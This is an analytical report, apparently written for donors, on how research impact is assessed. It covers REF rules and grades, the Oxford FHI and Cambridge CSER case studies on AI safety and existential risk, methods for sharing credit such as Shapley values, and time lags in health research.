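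For REF 2029, the impact must have occurred between 1 August 2020 and 31 July 2028, and the research behind it must date from between 1 January 2008 and 31 December 2028. An impact can begin before the impact period or continue after it, but the panel grades only the part that falls within it and gives no credit for benefits expected later. An early-stage impact is eligible if something has already changed, so a new regulation could count in 2028, but not the accidents it might later prevent.

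A department can resubmit an impact that it reported in 2014 or 2021 if the effects have continued, but it has to tell the panel. Only the new effects count.

The research must also belong to the university that submits it. When a researcher moves, the credit for earlier work stays with the old employer. Departments can't use research done solely by students, or by visiting professors employed by another university. These rules make sense for distributing money among universities, but it would be odd for a donor to copy them, because a donor who funded a doctoral student's project would presumably want to know what came of it.

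### Reach, significance and stars

Panels judge impact on two criteria, reach and significance. In 2021 they took reach to mean the extent and diversity of the people or organisations that benefited, and significance to mean how much difference the impact made to them. Panels did not judge reach only by the number of beneficiaries or their geographic spread, so a treatment for a rare disease could have wide reach if it got to most of the few hundred people with it. Under REF 2029, panels must likewise disregard where an impact occurred, so a change in one town is eligible for the highest grade.

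Panels in 2021 combined the two criteria in a single judgement and gave impact one of these grades:

| Grade | Impact, in terms of reach and significance |
|---|---|
| 4 stars | Outstanding |
| 3 stars | Very considerable |
| 2 stars | Considerable |
| 1 star | Recognised but modest |
| Unclassified | Little or none, or not eligible |

For 2029, the four main panels have agreed on shared definitions for the first time. REF 2029 (2026) describes this as a move towards consistency between subjects, with no change in the quality expected at each level.

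The adjectives leave it unclear where "considerable" ends and "very considerable" begins, or how a panel should compare a slight benefit to a million people with a great benefit to a hundred. An outsider could check the Thai scores for drug evaluations, but those scores measured proxies for impact. REF panels try to judge the impact itself, so nobody outside the panel can work out the grade from the documents.

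The stars are meant to be a fixed standard. REF 2021 described "world-leading" quality, the top level for research, as an absolute standard within each subject. A REF panel has no quota and could in principle give every case four stars. The Payback ratings of the 29 heart and stroke grants, by contrast, were relative to the rest of the set.

### From three grades to a department's result

Suppose a department of 30 people submits three cases, and the panel gives them 4, 4 and 3 stars. Each case counts equally, so the department's impact sub-profile, the share of its impact work at each star level, is two-thirds at four stars and one-third at three. Suppose also that the panel has judged the department's outputs and research environment as shown here.

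| Element | Weight | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 25% | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| Outputs | 55% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Strategy, people and environment | 20% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Overall profile | 100% | 49% | 43% | 8% |

To get the overall four-star figure, the REF team multiplies each element's four-star share by its weight and adds the results:

(0.25 × 66.7) + (0.55 × 40) + (0.20 × 50) = 48.7, which rounds to 49%

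Impact makes up 25% of the department's overall result, so each of its three cases counts for about 8%. If the panel had found that the research behind the third case did not underpin the impact, the three-star share would have dropped from 43% to 35%, and about 8% of the profile would have been unclassified. If a department submits only one case, that case determines the full 25%.

Since 2021, the main funding formula in England has paid four times as much for four-star work as for three-star work, and nothing for anything lower. With grades of 4, 4 and 3, the example department earns 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 units of impact funding. Raising the three-star case to four stars would bring that to 12, an increase of a third, while dropping it to two stars would lose only one unit. A department with money to improve its cases would do best to spend it on a case that is close to four stars.

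The funding bodies publish the sub-profile but not the grade of each case. The example department's results show that two of its three cases probably got four stars, but not which two. Readers can work out a case's grade if the department's sub-profile shows 100% at one level, since every case then got that grade, or if a small department submits only one case. In REF 2029, the head of each university receives a short confidential explanation of the results, and there is no appeal.

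### The national results

The grades have been high. In 2014 panels gave four stars to 44% of impact work and three stars to another 40%. In 2021 about half got four stars, and the share with at least three rose from 84% to 87%. The two sets of figures don't cover quite the same thing, because the 2014 impact grade also included a statement about how each department supported impact. In 2021 that statement became part of the environment grade.

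The published percentages are not enough to explain the increase. Research may have become more useful, or universities may have become better at choosing and writing up their cases after seeing what did well the first time. Panels may also have become more generous.

The percentages describe only the small number of cases that departments submitted, which they picked as the best available. They don't show that 87% of British research has a very considerable impact. RAND Europe's later analysis of the 2021 case studies has the same limitation. Such a collection can show what kinds of benefit universities claim and where they claim to have produced them, but not how often research achieves nothing, because departments had no reason to write up their failures.

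The high grades also make it hard for a funder to distinguish among its best work. When half of all impact work gets four stars, the top grade covers everything from a solid success to a change that affected millions of people. This may not matter much to a government dividing money among universities, but it would matter to a donor who believes that a few grants do most of the good and so needs to tell the very best grants from the merely good ones.

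## What happened when AI safety research was submitted to the REF?

British universities have submitted AI safety research to the REF under philosophy. Oxford submitted one case study in 2014 and another in 2021, both about its Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Cambridge submitted one in 2021 about its Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). All three are public, so outsiders can compare the universities' claims with the evidence they cited.

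The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history he admits is not unbiased, Sandberg (2024) describes how FHI's researchers looked for important topics that others had overlooked, showed that progress was possible, and moved on once a wider field had formed. If this approach works, its largest effects come years later through other people's work, so they are hard to trace back to FHI.

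### Oxford in 2014

The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* is about existential risk, which Bostrom defines as a threat of premature extinction for intelligent life from Earth, or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential. One of the listed papers is about what he and his co-authors call the "anthropic shadow". Because nobody would be alive to record a catastrophe that killed everyone, a past without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The document mentions AI only in a list of dangers that one book covers.

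Oxford's main evidence of impact was that organisations had asked Bostrom for advice, including the consulting firm Booz Allen, the arms manufacturer BAE Systems and a US State Department forum. He also sat on a World Economic Forum council that later proposed an international mechanism for preventing catastrophic risks. Oxford counted his lectures and interviews too, along with a BBC article that 1.2 million people read in a day. The only written testimony came from a BBC education correspondent.

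Very little of this describes an actual change. For example, Bostrom advised a meeting on biomedical risk, the Royal Society published a report of the meeting, and the report reached a US presidential commission on bioethics. Oxford then quoted the commission's summary of that day's session, which called the session "rich in input".

The insurance company Amlin provides better evidence, because it valued Bostrom's advice enough to put £900,000 towards a joint research project with FHI. But the money paid for more research, and Oxford didn't report that Amlin had changed how it insured anything.

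### Oxford in 2021

The University of Oxford's *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* centres on Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which is about how people could keep control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. According to Sandberg, the book started as one chapter of a longer work on existential risk and outgrew it. Oxford also listed work by other FHI researchers, including a paper, written with a DeepMind researcher, on AI systems that people can safely interrupt.

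Oxford claimed that this research had changed public understanding, government policy, the policies of companies and other institutions, and philanthropy. As evidence of the change in public understanding, it reported that the book had sold over 250,000 copies and reached more than 7 million people. The second figure appears to come from adding 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on the TED website to 2.2 million on YouTube. This counts views rather than people, and watching a short talk isn't the same as reading the book. The quotations from readers, one of whom wanted to change careers to work on the problem, are more useful. They are evidence of conceptual use, though Oxford selected them.

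Oxford listed recommendations by two parliamentary committees and an informal group of parliamentarians as examples of FHI's impact on government policy. All three groups had drawn on evidence or comments from FHI researchers. Oxford also said that FHI had contributed to "emerging policies" at DeepMind, the Bank of England and other institutions, but supported this with a list of talks and a seminar.

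Oxford had firmer evidence of impact from a 2020 report on how AI developers can make claims that others can verify. OpenAI led the report and said it would adopt several of the recommendations. Oxford described the FHI contributors as "led by Miles Brundage", but its own staff table shows that he left the university in August 2018, 20 months before the report came out. Other Oxford researchers did contribute, so a weaker version of the claim is still true.

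### Cambridge in 2021

Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded CSER in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* covers CSER's research on obligations to future generations and on how science deals with extreme risks. It also covers structured expert elicitation, a way of collecting expert judgements designed to limit bias when data are scarce.

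Some of the claims rest on very weak evidence. Cambridge said that CSER had significantly influenced a European Commission white paper on AI, and supported this with a copy of the advice CSER had sent. The document shows what CSER recommended but not how the Commission used the advice. Cambridge also cited attendance at invitation-only policy meetings.

The claim about Parliament is much stronger. A 2018 paper recommended setting up an all-party parliamentary group for future generations. These informal groups can't make law, but they can hold events and bring ideas to ministers and MPs. CSER researchers then created the group with members of both houses, and CSER hosted its secretariat for the first year. The group's coordinator wrote that it "would not exist" without CSER's research. Lord Bird, who became its co-chair, confirmed that without CSER's work he would not have started his campaign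 for a Future Generations Bill and the draft bill would not exist.

The coordinator's account is easy to believe because CSER's own staff helped found the group. It is harder to tell what the group changed. Cambridge could offer only a few early signs, such as advice to civil servants and mentions in parliamentary debates. The 2018 paper is also missing from the six works that Cambridge listed as underpinning its case. This may be because one of its authors was a doctoral student at the time, but Cambridge didn't explain the omission.

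One of the witnesses apparently had ties to the researchers. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary and vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, praised the Initiative's collaboration with Cambridge researchers. A page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists a "Des Brown", apparently the same man, as one of its research affiliates. He may well have been right about the collaboration, but the case did not mention the connection.

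### How much the evidence proves

The evidence in the three cases falls into four types, from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | Examples | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: people saw or heard the work | TED talk views; a seminar at the Bank of England | Whether anyone then thought or acted differently |
| Sequence: researchers gave advice, and a similar decision followed | Parliamentary recommendations after FHI evidence | Whether the decision would have been the same anyway |
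| Testimonial: someone involved says the research was necessary | The group for future generations; Lord Bird's bill | Whether the witness is independent, and right |
| Record from the time: the people deciding gave their reasons | OpenAI's statement on the 2020 report | How much each reason mattered, and whether action followed |

Testimonials are the only type of evidence that directly addresses what would have happened without the research. But the university chooses who writes them, and the writers know why it is asking, so a record made for another purpose can be more convincing even if it establishes less.

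### Did Parliament take FHI's advice?

Oxford made an easily checked claim that testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher, had informed a parliamentary committee's recommendation to set up a standing commission on AI.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's transcript, *Oral evidence* (2016), shows that he testified on 24 May 2016, whereas Oxford gave the date as 24 March. More importantly, an MP asked him whether AI needed its own ethics council, since the government was already planning one for data science. He answered that data science ethics might be "about the right level of foundation for it now" and that the question might need another look in a few years, which falls short of calling for a new commission.

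The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) cites joint written evidence in which FHI, CSER and two other organisations proposed a commission modelled on Baroness Warnock's inquiry into the ethics of IVF in the early 1980s. The committee also quoted Cotton-Barratt's view that the UK was "world-leading" in this research and repeated the phrase in its conclusions. Oxford therefore had a better claim than the one it made, which credited the wrong evidence.

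Others besides FHI also pushed for a commission. The campaign group Future Advocacy suggested the Warnock model too, and Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, had praised it earlier in the same hearing. Nesta, an innovation foundation, had published its own proposal for a "Machine Intelligence Commission" that February. The committee received 67 written submissions in all. FHI seems to have contributed, but the committee could easily have made the same recommendation without it. CSER signed the same written evidence, so it has as good a claim as FHI, but Cambridge didn't use it. Oxford claimed only that the committee had made the recommendation, and didn't say that the government had acted on it.

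### One report and two universities

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report on how criminals, governments and others could use AI to do harm, suggested that AI researchers should sometimes assess the risks of their results before publishing them. The University of Cambridge also claimed that OpenAI followed this advice in early 2019, when it "delayed publication of some of its results in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

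The timing is consistent with Cambridge's claim. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing concern about malicious use. But Cambridge's evidence was a testimonial from a programme lead at the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI organisations, and not from anyone who had made the decision at OpenAI.

Two of the report's authors, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI, and the lead author, Brundage, joined the company after he left Oxford. The report may have persuaded OpenAI to be more careful, or OpenAI's staff may have contributed a view they already held. The phrase "the CSER recommendation" leaves out the second possibility. A good test would be to ask the people who decided on the delay what they would have done without the report.

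The University of Oxford also listed the report among its underpinning research. It didn't tie any particular impact to the report, whereas Cambridge gave the report its own section. The REF allows both universities to use the report, so adding up the impact of the two cases would count it twice. Of the 26 authors, four appear in Oxford's staff table and another four in Cambridge's. Neither university named the other 18 as its researchers.

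The two universities' claims overlap in other ways. In 2014 the University of Oxford counted the new centre at Cambridge as an effect of Bostrom's work. In 2021 Cambridge said that CSER had inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk. This appears to be the report that Oxford's FHI wrote and launched at the Finnish Embassy in London, according to *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report* (2017).

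### Counting a funder's money as impact

The University of Oxford also claimed credit for making AI safety a focus of philanthropy. Its main example was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which had committed $114,813,767 since 2015 to projects on potential risks from advanced AI.

This case has the best evidence of influence of the three. Open Philanthropy had recommended *Superintelligence* in a 2015 report on AI risk, and in 2016 its chief executive publicly named the book as one of the reasons he had come to take the risk seriously. Neither had an obvious reason to think about a university's 2021 REF submission. Oxford added an email from a programme officer, who called FHI an "invaluable pioneer and thought partner". Still, the book was one of several reasons, so the whole sum can't be attributed to it, and Oxford didn't suggest what share should be.

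A bigger problem is that the money is an input. It pays for people to try to make AI safer, but they may fail. The REF can still count a change in a foundation's priorities as impact, and Sandberg also treats it as a success because he considers directing money to a field one of the aims of field-building. But the impact Oxford described would have been just as large if Bostrom had been wrong about the danger and every dollar had been wasted.

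Open Philanthropy was also one of FHI's main funders, with more than $14 million in grants. If the $114.8 million included any of them, Oxford was counting part of its own income as impact. The programme officer's email has a similar weakness, because praising FHI's work also meant praising Open Philanthropy's decision to fund it.

For a donor grading its own grants, this reasoning would be circular. Suppose a foundation gives a philosopher $1 million, and his arguments convince it to spend another $50 million on AI safety. If the foundation counts the $50 million as the impact of the first grant, that grant will look better the more the foundation spends, even if the later grants achieve nothing. The foundation would do better to grade the later grants on their results first, then decide how much credit the philosopher deserves.

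None of the three cases shows that a risk became smaller. The REF didn't require them to, so some of the claimed impacts might not have helped. For example, after testimony from Bostrom, a House of Lords committee recommended funding more doctoral places in AI, and Oxford counted this as an impact. More doctoral students could lead to more safety research, or to faster progress towards the machines that Bostrom was worried about.

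### What grades did the cases get?

Nobody outside the REF knows what happened when AI safety research was submitted, because the REF publishes only each department's impact sub-profile. The 2014 figures come from the archived results of that year's REF, and the 2021 figures come from REF 2021's *Results and submissions*.

| Submission | 4 stars | 3 stars | 2 stars | 1 star | Unclassified | Possible grades for the case |
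|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford 2014 | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2 to 4 stars |
| Oxford 2021 | 43.8% | 25.0% | 18.7% | 0% | 12.5% | 2 to 4 stars, or unclassified |
| Cambridge 2021 | 66.7% | 16.6% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 2 to 4 stars |

In 2014 the panel rated all of Oxford's impact work at two stars or higher, so the case about Bostrom's research must have received at least two. The figures don't show whether it received two, three or four.

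REF 2021's *Impact case study database* shows that Oxford's philosophers submitted eight cases, so each was worth 12.5% of the sub-profile. The unclassified share therefore equals one case, which received no credit. The four-star share equals three and a half cases, evidently because the panel could split a borderline case between two levels. The AI case could have received any grade in this range. If each case were equally likely to be the unclassified one, the AI case would have a one in eight chance of being it.

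That one case was expensive for the department. Times Higher Education's *REF 2021* (2022) reports that Oxford fell from first place in philosophy to 19th, as its overall average dropped from 3.31 stars to 3.14. If the unclassified case had received four stars, it would have raised the average by:

4 × 12.5% × 25% = 0.125

This would have made up most of the difference. There is no published record of which case failed or why, so it would be premature to conclude that the REF punished Oxford for its work on AI. REF 2021 (2022) also cautions that the profiles from the two rounds are not directly comparable.

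The University of Cambridge's *Success in REF 2021 for Cambridge's Department of History and Philosophy* reports that four of the six cases received four stars. The sub-profile implies that one of the other two received three stars and the other received two. Without further information, the probability that the CSER case received a top grade is two in three. The statement lists "the regulation of artificial intelligence" among the subjects of the six cases but doesn't link any subject to a grade.

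### What became of the claimed impacts

The University of Cambridge's public summary, *Existential risk*, repeats the claims about the parliamentary group and the campaign for a bill. It includes none of the testimonials and no later results, so readers can't tell whether the group or the campaign led to a change in the law or in how the government plans for the future.

FHI closed in 2024. Its Centre for the Governance of AI, which Oxford had included in the 2021 case, had already become an independent organisation. Oxford could still resubmit *Superintelligence* in 2028 if the book has had new effects.

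The philanthropic impact has grown. In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed about three times as much to AI safety as the total Oxford reported for the period since 2015. If Oxford made the same argument again, it could claim a much larger impact without showing that the money had made AI safer.

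## How do the frameworks credit influence shared among many people and works?

Most effects of research have several causes, so an assessor has to decide how much of an effect each contributor can claim. The REF applies a threshold, under which any department whose research made a material contribution to an impact can claim the whole impact. Oxford and Cambridge could therefore both use the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

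An assessor could give each contributor a fraction of the effect, so that the credits add up to 100%. Economists do this when they estimate the return on medical research and credit one country's researchers with a fixed percentage of a health gain. Or the assessor could write a contribution account, which describes what the research did alongside the other causes without putting a number on its share.

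Suppose a government starts to require safety tests for AI models after five research groups have each supplied something it needed. Under a threshold, each group claims full credit for the requirement. Dividing the credit into fractions avoids counting the requirement five times, but the assessor needs a reason for giving one group 20% and another 40%. It can also discourage collaboration, because a group that brings in a partner has to share its credit. A contribution account might explain that one group invented the test and another persuaded officials to use it, but it doesn't give the funder anything to rank.

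### The Future of Work programme

Buxton and Hanney designed the Payback Framework for health research, where clinical guidelines often cite the studies behind them. Klautzer, Hanney and colleagues tried it on social science, which has fewer such records, in *Assessing policy and practice impacts of social science research* (2011). They assessed Future of Work, a programme of 27 projects that began in 1998 and on which the UK's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) had spent £4 million. The projects covered topics such as the minimum wage, trade unions and how mothers decide whether to return to their jobs.

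According to the full evaluation, which RAND published in 2007, the evaluators read the ESRC's files and interviewed six people who knew the programme well. They surveyed the lead researchers, got answers for 22 of the 27 projects, and telephoned people whom the researchers had named as users of their work. They also wrote four case studies covering six grants, chosen because the evaluators expected to find a lot of impact, so they don't show what a typical grant achieved.

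The evaluators kept Payback's model of the research process but changed its categories of benefit. People broadly agree on what counts as better health, whereas a change at work may help employees at their employer's expense. The evaluators therefore replaced "benefits" with "impacts" and recorded changes without deciding whether they were good. A donor who did the same for AI safety would still have to judge whether each change made anyone safer.

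The lead researchers reported 50 impacts on policy, some of which left clear records. For example, the House of Lords cited one team's research in a judgment on unfair dismissal, and a member of the same team wrote guidance on employment law for the government. Researchers from six projects took nine temporary posts in government, and the case studies suggested that the largest impacts on policy came about through such posts.

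One of these researchers was a psychologist who had surveyed women about returning to work after having a baby. In 2003 she joined the government's Women and Equality Unit, where she worked on policy documents and commissioned studies from at least three other research groups. Interviewees said her research had contributed to policy debates, largely because she was good at reaching officials. It is hard to divide the credit between her findings and her own efforts.

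Most of the influence was harder to trace. Of the 22 researchers, 18 could name an organisation whose policies they had affected, but fewer could name a policy. The evaluators report 14 in one place and one in another, where they may have counted only researchers who pointed to documents citing their work. The users couldn't name a policy that any single project had changed. They often knew a researcher's work in general but didn't remember the details of a study. Greenhalgh and colleagues quote another evaluation, of psychology projects funded by the same council, which also found it easier to connect an impact with a researcher's whole body of work than with one project.

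Confidentiality also kept the evaluators from reporting some impacts. The researchers had promised anonymity to the firms they studied, so the evaluators couldn't ask those firms what they had changed. Some people asked the evaluators not to publish an impact, for example because the evidence had undermined an existing policy or helped officials avoid a mistake. Some of these impacts were not minor. AI safety funders may often have this problem, since a company that drops a risky plan after reading a paper has little reason to announce it.

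Lead researchers reported fewer impacts for projects that had ended longer ago. The evaluators couldn't tell whether the researchers had forgotten the older impacts or the later projects had done better.

Much of the research described what RAND calls the "lie of the land" in British workplaces, and officials used it conceptually, to understand the subject better. To record how the research was used, the evaluators asked researchers to rate each policy impact from 1 (mostly instrumental) to 5 (mostly general), and to say whether the programme's contribution was small, moderate or considerable. The evaluators obtained both ratings for only 12 policies.

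The scale keeps conceptual use in the results, but it measures how general the influence was, not how much it mattered. A 5 could mean that a ministry had come to see a problem differently or that a few officials vaguely remembered a seminar. The contribution ratings also aren't fractions of a total, so if four researchers influenced the same policy, all four could call their contribution considerable.

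The programme also employed Robert Taylor, a former *Financial Times* journalist, who wrote seven booklets explaining its research to policymakers. Policymakers told the evaluators that the booklets were among the most important ways they learned about the research, but none of the lead researchers rated them as the most important. If a minister changes her mind after reading a booklet about five projects, the credit could go to the five teams, to Taylor or to all of them.

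MacDonogh and colleagues describe the same difficulty with reviews that combine many studies, because it is unclear whether the reviewers or the original authors should get the credit. They also report a criticism that the UK system encourages academics to seek impact from a single study, regardless of how it fits with the rest of the evidence. A minister would usually do better to rely on a good review, so a funder who credits only original studies may undervalue some of the most useful work.

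### Methods for tracing shared influence

Some evaluators study the relationships through which research spreads and spend less effort tying effects to single projects. The EU-funded SIAMPI project looked for "productive interactions" between researchers and other people. It sorted these interactions into direct personal contacts, indirect contacts such as publications, and financial or material links.

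Greenhalgh and colleagues describe a 2011 application by Molas-Gallart and Tang, who asked how social scientists at a Welsh university supported local businesses. They gave separate questionnaires to the researchers and the people the researchers dealt with. They found few, if any, direct links between a study and an effect. Academics were helping firms develop new business models through a network of formal and informal collaborations, many of which had not yet had an identifiable impact.

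An evaluator can record interactions like these years before any policy changes. The Dutch evaluators who developed the idea argue that research can't have an impact without such interactions. Even if they are right, many interactions have no effect. A map of interactions would show all the seminars and meetings that Oxford listed in its REF cases, including those that changed nobody's mind.

Contribution mapping, which Kok and Schuit proposed in 2012, covers more of the context around a project. It divides the research process into formulation, production and extension, and records what people, including those with no link to the project, did in each phase to bring the research and its possible users together. It describes how a network of people, documents and technologies changed, without attributing the change to any one of them.

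Evaluators had made little use of contribution mapping when Greenhalgh and colleagues reviewed it in 2016, but the psychologist's work illustrates what it could record. In the formulation phase, she designed her first study without help from policymakers. During production, a corporate sponsor supplied vouchers for nappies, which encouraged women to complete the questionnaires. In the extension phase, the programme's director used his contacts to help her reach officials, who were already interested in working parents for their own reasons. From a map of these contributions, the ESRC could infer that introductions mattered as well as money, but not how much each mattered.

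In *Progressing research impact assessment*, Morton (2015) offers her Research Contribution Framework, a method that researchers can use on their own work. A team studies the context, including other pressures for change, and sets out a chain of steps from the research to the final outcome. The team then lists the assumptions and risks at each step, looks for evidence and for gaps in it, and writes up a "contribution story".

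Morton's example is a study of calls about sexual health to ChildLine Scotland, a helpline for children. The main steps in the chain were as follows.

| Step | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | The right people came across the research | 114 people attended the launch; 6,800 teachers got a briefing |
| Awareness | Practitioners found it useful and adapted it for training | Their own accounts; feedback from the launch |
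| Knowledge | Parents and teachers changed their views | Use of the research by health workers and ChildLine |
| Practice | Children got better support and sex education | Changes to training courses; use in a health board's strategy |
| Outcome | Adults dealt with children's concerns | An evaluation of parents' behaviour (150 people); views on teachers' behaviour (800 people) |

The evidence is strongest at the top of the table, where counting is easy. The data in the last row are about adults, so the benefit to children is inferred. Morton doesn't compare these teachers with others who never got the briefing. She also worked at the research centre that had carried out the study with ChildLine. Even so, she found many examples of people using the partnership's research but only three clear links to wider change.

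Morton says she knows of no robust way to establish what would have happened without the research, and that this remains partly "open to speculation". Her method starts from the question of how the research contributed, and is less suited to finding out whether it did. She warns that people looking back may claim too much if they don't examine other explanations properly.

Michael Quinn Patton, an evaluator she cites, argues that counterfactuals are meaningless in a complex system because too many things affect one another. It would be fairer to call them very uncertain. A donor choosing between another helpline study and something else still needs a rough idea of what would happen without the study.

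Morton reports that her work became the basis of a four-star REF case study, so a contribution account can apparently serve as evidence in a threshold test. The account describes the part the research played, and a panel then decides whether that part was big enough.

### Two funders and a benefit worth 100

A donor who wants to rank grants needs a number for each one. The obvious choice is counterfactual credit, the benefit that occurred minus the benefit that would have occurred without the grant. Suppose Funder A and Funder B each make one grant, and an AI company then adopts a test that catches dangerous behaviour in its models, producing a benefit of 100 units.

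If A pays the researchers, B pays for their computers and the test needs both, removing either grant would remove the whole benefit. Each funder therefore gets credit for all 100, and the credits add up to 200. If the funders had instead supported rival teams that invented equally good tests, and the company would have adopted either one, removing one grant would change nothing. Each funder would then get 0, even though there would have been no test if neither had paid.

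The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids both results. It treats the grants as if they arrived one at a time, and credits each with whatever it adds to those already there. A funder's Shapley value is the average of what its grant adds over every possible order of arrival. With two grants, there are two orders. If the test needs both grants, the first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 100, so each funder gets (0 + 100) / 2 = 50. If either grant is enough, the first adds 100 and the second adds nothing, so each funder again gets 50.

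The shares aren't always equal. Suppose A's researchers could have built a crude test worth 40 without B's computers, but the computers would have been useless on their own. A adds 40 if it comes first and 100 if it comes last, for an average of 70. B adds 0 if it comes first and 60 if it comes last, for an average of 30.

| | Both grants needed | Either grant enough | A can do some of it alone |
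|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit with A only | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Benefit with B only | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Benefit with both | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Counterfactual credit (A, B) | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 100, 60 |
| Shapley credit (A, B) | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 70, 30 |

A threshold has the same weakness as counterfactual credit. When the test needs both grants, both funders meet the threshold and each claims the full 100. When either grant is enough, neither is necessary, so on a strict reading neither funder meets the threshold and nobody gets credit for the test.

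The choice of method can change how grants rank. Suppose a test needed two grants and produced a benefit of 100, while a third grant of the same size produced a benefit of 60 by itself. Counterfactual credit gives each of the first two grants 100, ranking them above the third, while Shapley credit gives each of them 50, ranking them below it.

If one foundation made all three grants, the Shapley ranking is more useful, because the two grants for the test produced 100 between them and two grants like the other one would have produced 120 for the same money. But if A is an independent funder and knows that B has already bought the computers, A's grant adds 100 to the test project and would add only 60 elsewhere, so counterfactual credit leads A to the right decision.

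With the rival teams, Shapley credit of 50 might encourage A to pay for a duplicate again. Counterfactual credit of 0 would give A a reason to stop, which is fine as long as B continues. If B stops for the same reason, the whole benefit is lost. The two funders need to talk to each other whichever scoring rule they use.

Shapley credit has the advantage of being the only rule that meets four reasonable conditions for sharing credit. The credits must add up to the total benefit, contributors who always add the same amount must get the same credit, and a contributor who never adds anything must get none. When two separate effects are combined, each contributor's credit must be the sum of its credits for the two. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that the shares will help anyone decide what to fund next.

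A practical objection to the Shapley value is that it needs more counterfactuals than the method it replaces. With two funders there are four possible combinations of grants, including no grants, and only one of them happened. With ten contributors there are 1,024 combinations. An evaluator who struggles to say what would have happened without one grant is unlikely to have good estimates for all the other combinations.

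The shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. If the researchers count alongside the two funders, and the test needs all three, each funder's share falls from 50 to 33. Funder B could raise its share by sending its money through two grantmakers. Without counting the researchers, if the project needs both of these payments as well as A's, A and the two grantmakers get 33 each. The credit for B's money then rises to 67 in total, even though B contributes no more than before.

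Averaging over every order also ignores the actual order of events. If A's team had finished its test and the company had adopted it before B paid anyone, B's grant would have been wasted, but it would still get 50 unless the evaluator accounted for timing. Many funders would find it simpler to grade grants that depended on each other as a single project, with one cost and one benefit.

### Would somebody else have paid?

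All these calculations assume that nobody else would have paid for the work. If another donor might have paid for it, the grant usually deserves less credit than the research.

Suppose a donor pays for research that produces a benefit of 100. If the donor had refused, there was a 70% chance that another foundation would have paid. That foundation spent its money on a different project, which produced a benefit of 20. The grant's credit is the difference between the total benefit with it and the expected benefit without it:

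With the grant: 100 + 20 = 120

Without the grant: (0.7 × 100) + (0.3 × 20) = 76

Credit to the grant: 120 − 76 = 44

The research still deserves credit for 100. If the other foundation had been certain to pay, the grant would get only 20, for the project it freed that foundation to support. If nobody else would have paid, the grant would get the full 100.

The Future of Work evaluators asked in their case studies whether projects would have gone ahead without the programme's money. The psychologist thought that hers probably would have. Another team, which is anonymous, had failed to get funding for similar work, and the evaluators concluded that its results were directly attributable to the ESRC. That conclusion may be too strong, because the project may also have needed the money that an outside organisation and the researchers' own institutions added later. Still, the ESRC might rank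 the psychologist's project above the anonymous team's for the impact of the research but below it for the impact of the grant.

The programme provided introductions as well as money, and another funder could have replaced the money more easily. The psychologist was certain that the programme had helped her research and her career. Of the 22 lead researchers in the survey, 17 said that it had helped them form networks, and almost half felt that the director and the steering committee had given them direct access to policymakers.

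Researchers can only guess whether somebody else would have funded them, and they may not want to tell a funder that its money made no difference. Rejected applicants could provide better evidence. The ESRC received 221 applications for the first phase of the programme and supported 19. It could have asked the other 202 applicants, especially those who had narrowly missed out, whether they had found the money elsewhere, but the evaluators surveyed only people who had received grants. An AI safety funder could check on the applicants it narrowly rejected a year or two later. If most of them had gone ahead with other donors' money, its successful applicants could probably have done so too, since they were presumably at least as attractive to those donors.

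## How do the frameworks treat effects that are slow or consist of harm avoided?

A funder can find out within a year or two whether the applicants it rejected got money elsewhere. Research usually takes much longer to have an effect, so an assessor who grades a grant too early will miss most of its effects. Health researchers call this delay the time lag, and the estimate they quote most often is 17 years.

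### The 17-year figure

*The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured time lags in health research. Three of the sources it discusses arrived at 17 years by measuring different things. One team added up published figures for the time taken by successive steps between original research and clinical use. Another traced five advances in newborn care back through four generations of citations, a span of 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the other three. In the third source, a book about the drug industry, 17 years was the longest time from discovery to sale, and the average was 12.

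The first estimate is also less exact than it looks, because one of the figures the team added up was a range of 6 to 13 years. Allowing for that range gives a total of 17 to 23 years.

Most of the papers can't be compared because they measure time lags between different events. Some start when an ethics committee approves a study, others when a chemist first makes a drug or a journal publishes a trial. Some end at a guideline and others at a licence to sell. Only one paper followed research all the way to use in practice. Lags vary a great deal even when the start and end points are the same. In one study of British guidelines, half the cited papers were no more than eight years old, but the oldest was 49 years old.

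Morris and colleagues suggest that estimates of the lag may keep coming out at 17 years because citation indexes, other records and people's memories don't go back far enough to capture longer lags. Researchers can also measure a lag only when somebody eventually used the research. The average therefore covers only successes, and a funder can't use it to decide how long to wait before judging that a grant has failed.

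### From discovery to use

In *How long does biomedical research take?*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) tried to measure seven cases from the same start point to the same end point. The start was when somebody first defined a treatment or policy and chose it for testing, and the end was when the UK began a national effort to introduce it. The smoking case appears here as two rows.

| Treatment or policy | Years | Longest step |
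|---|---|---|
| Early treatment services for schizophrenia | 18 | First research on people to national policy (7) |
| Olanzapine, a drug for schizophrenia | 20 | Two steps of 5 years each, during and after the trials |
| Amlodipine, a drug for high blood pressure | 23 | First large trial to first research review (10) |
| Screening for aortic aneurysms | 26 | First large trial to first research review (14) |
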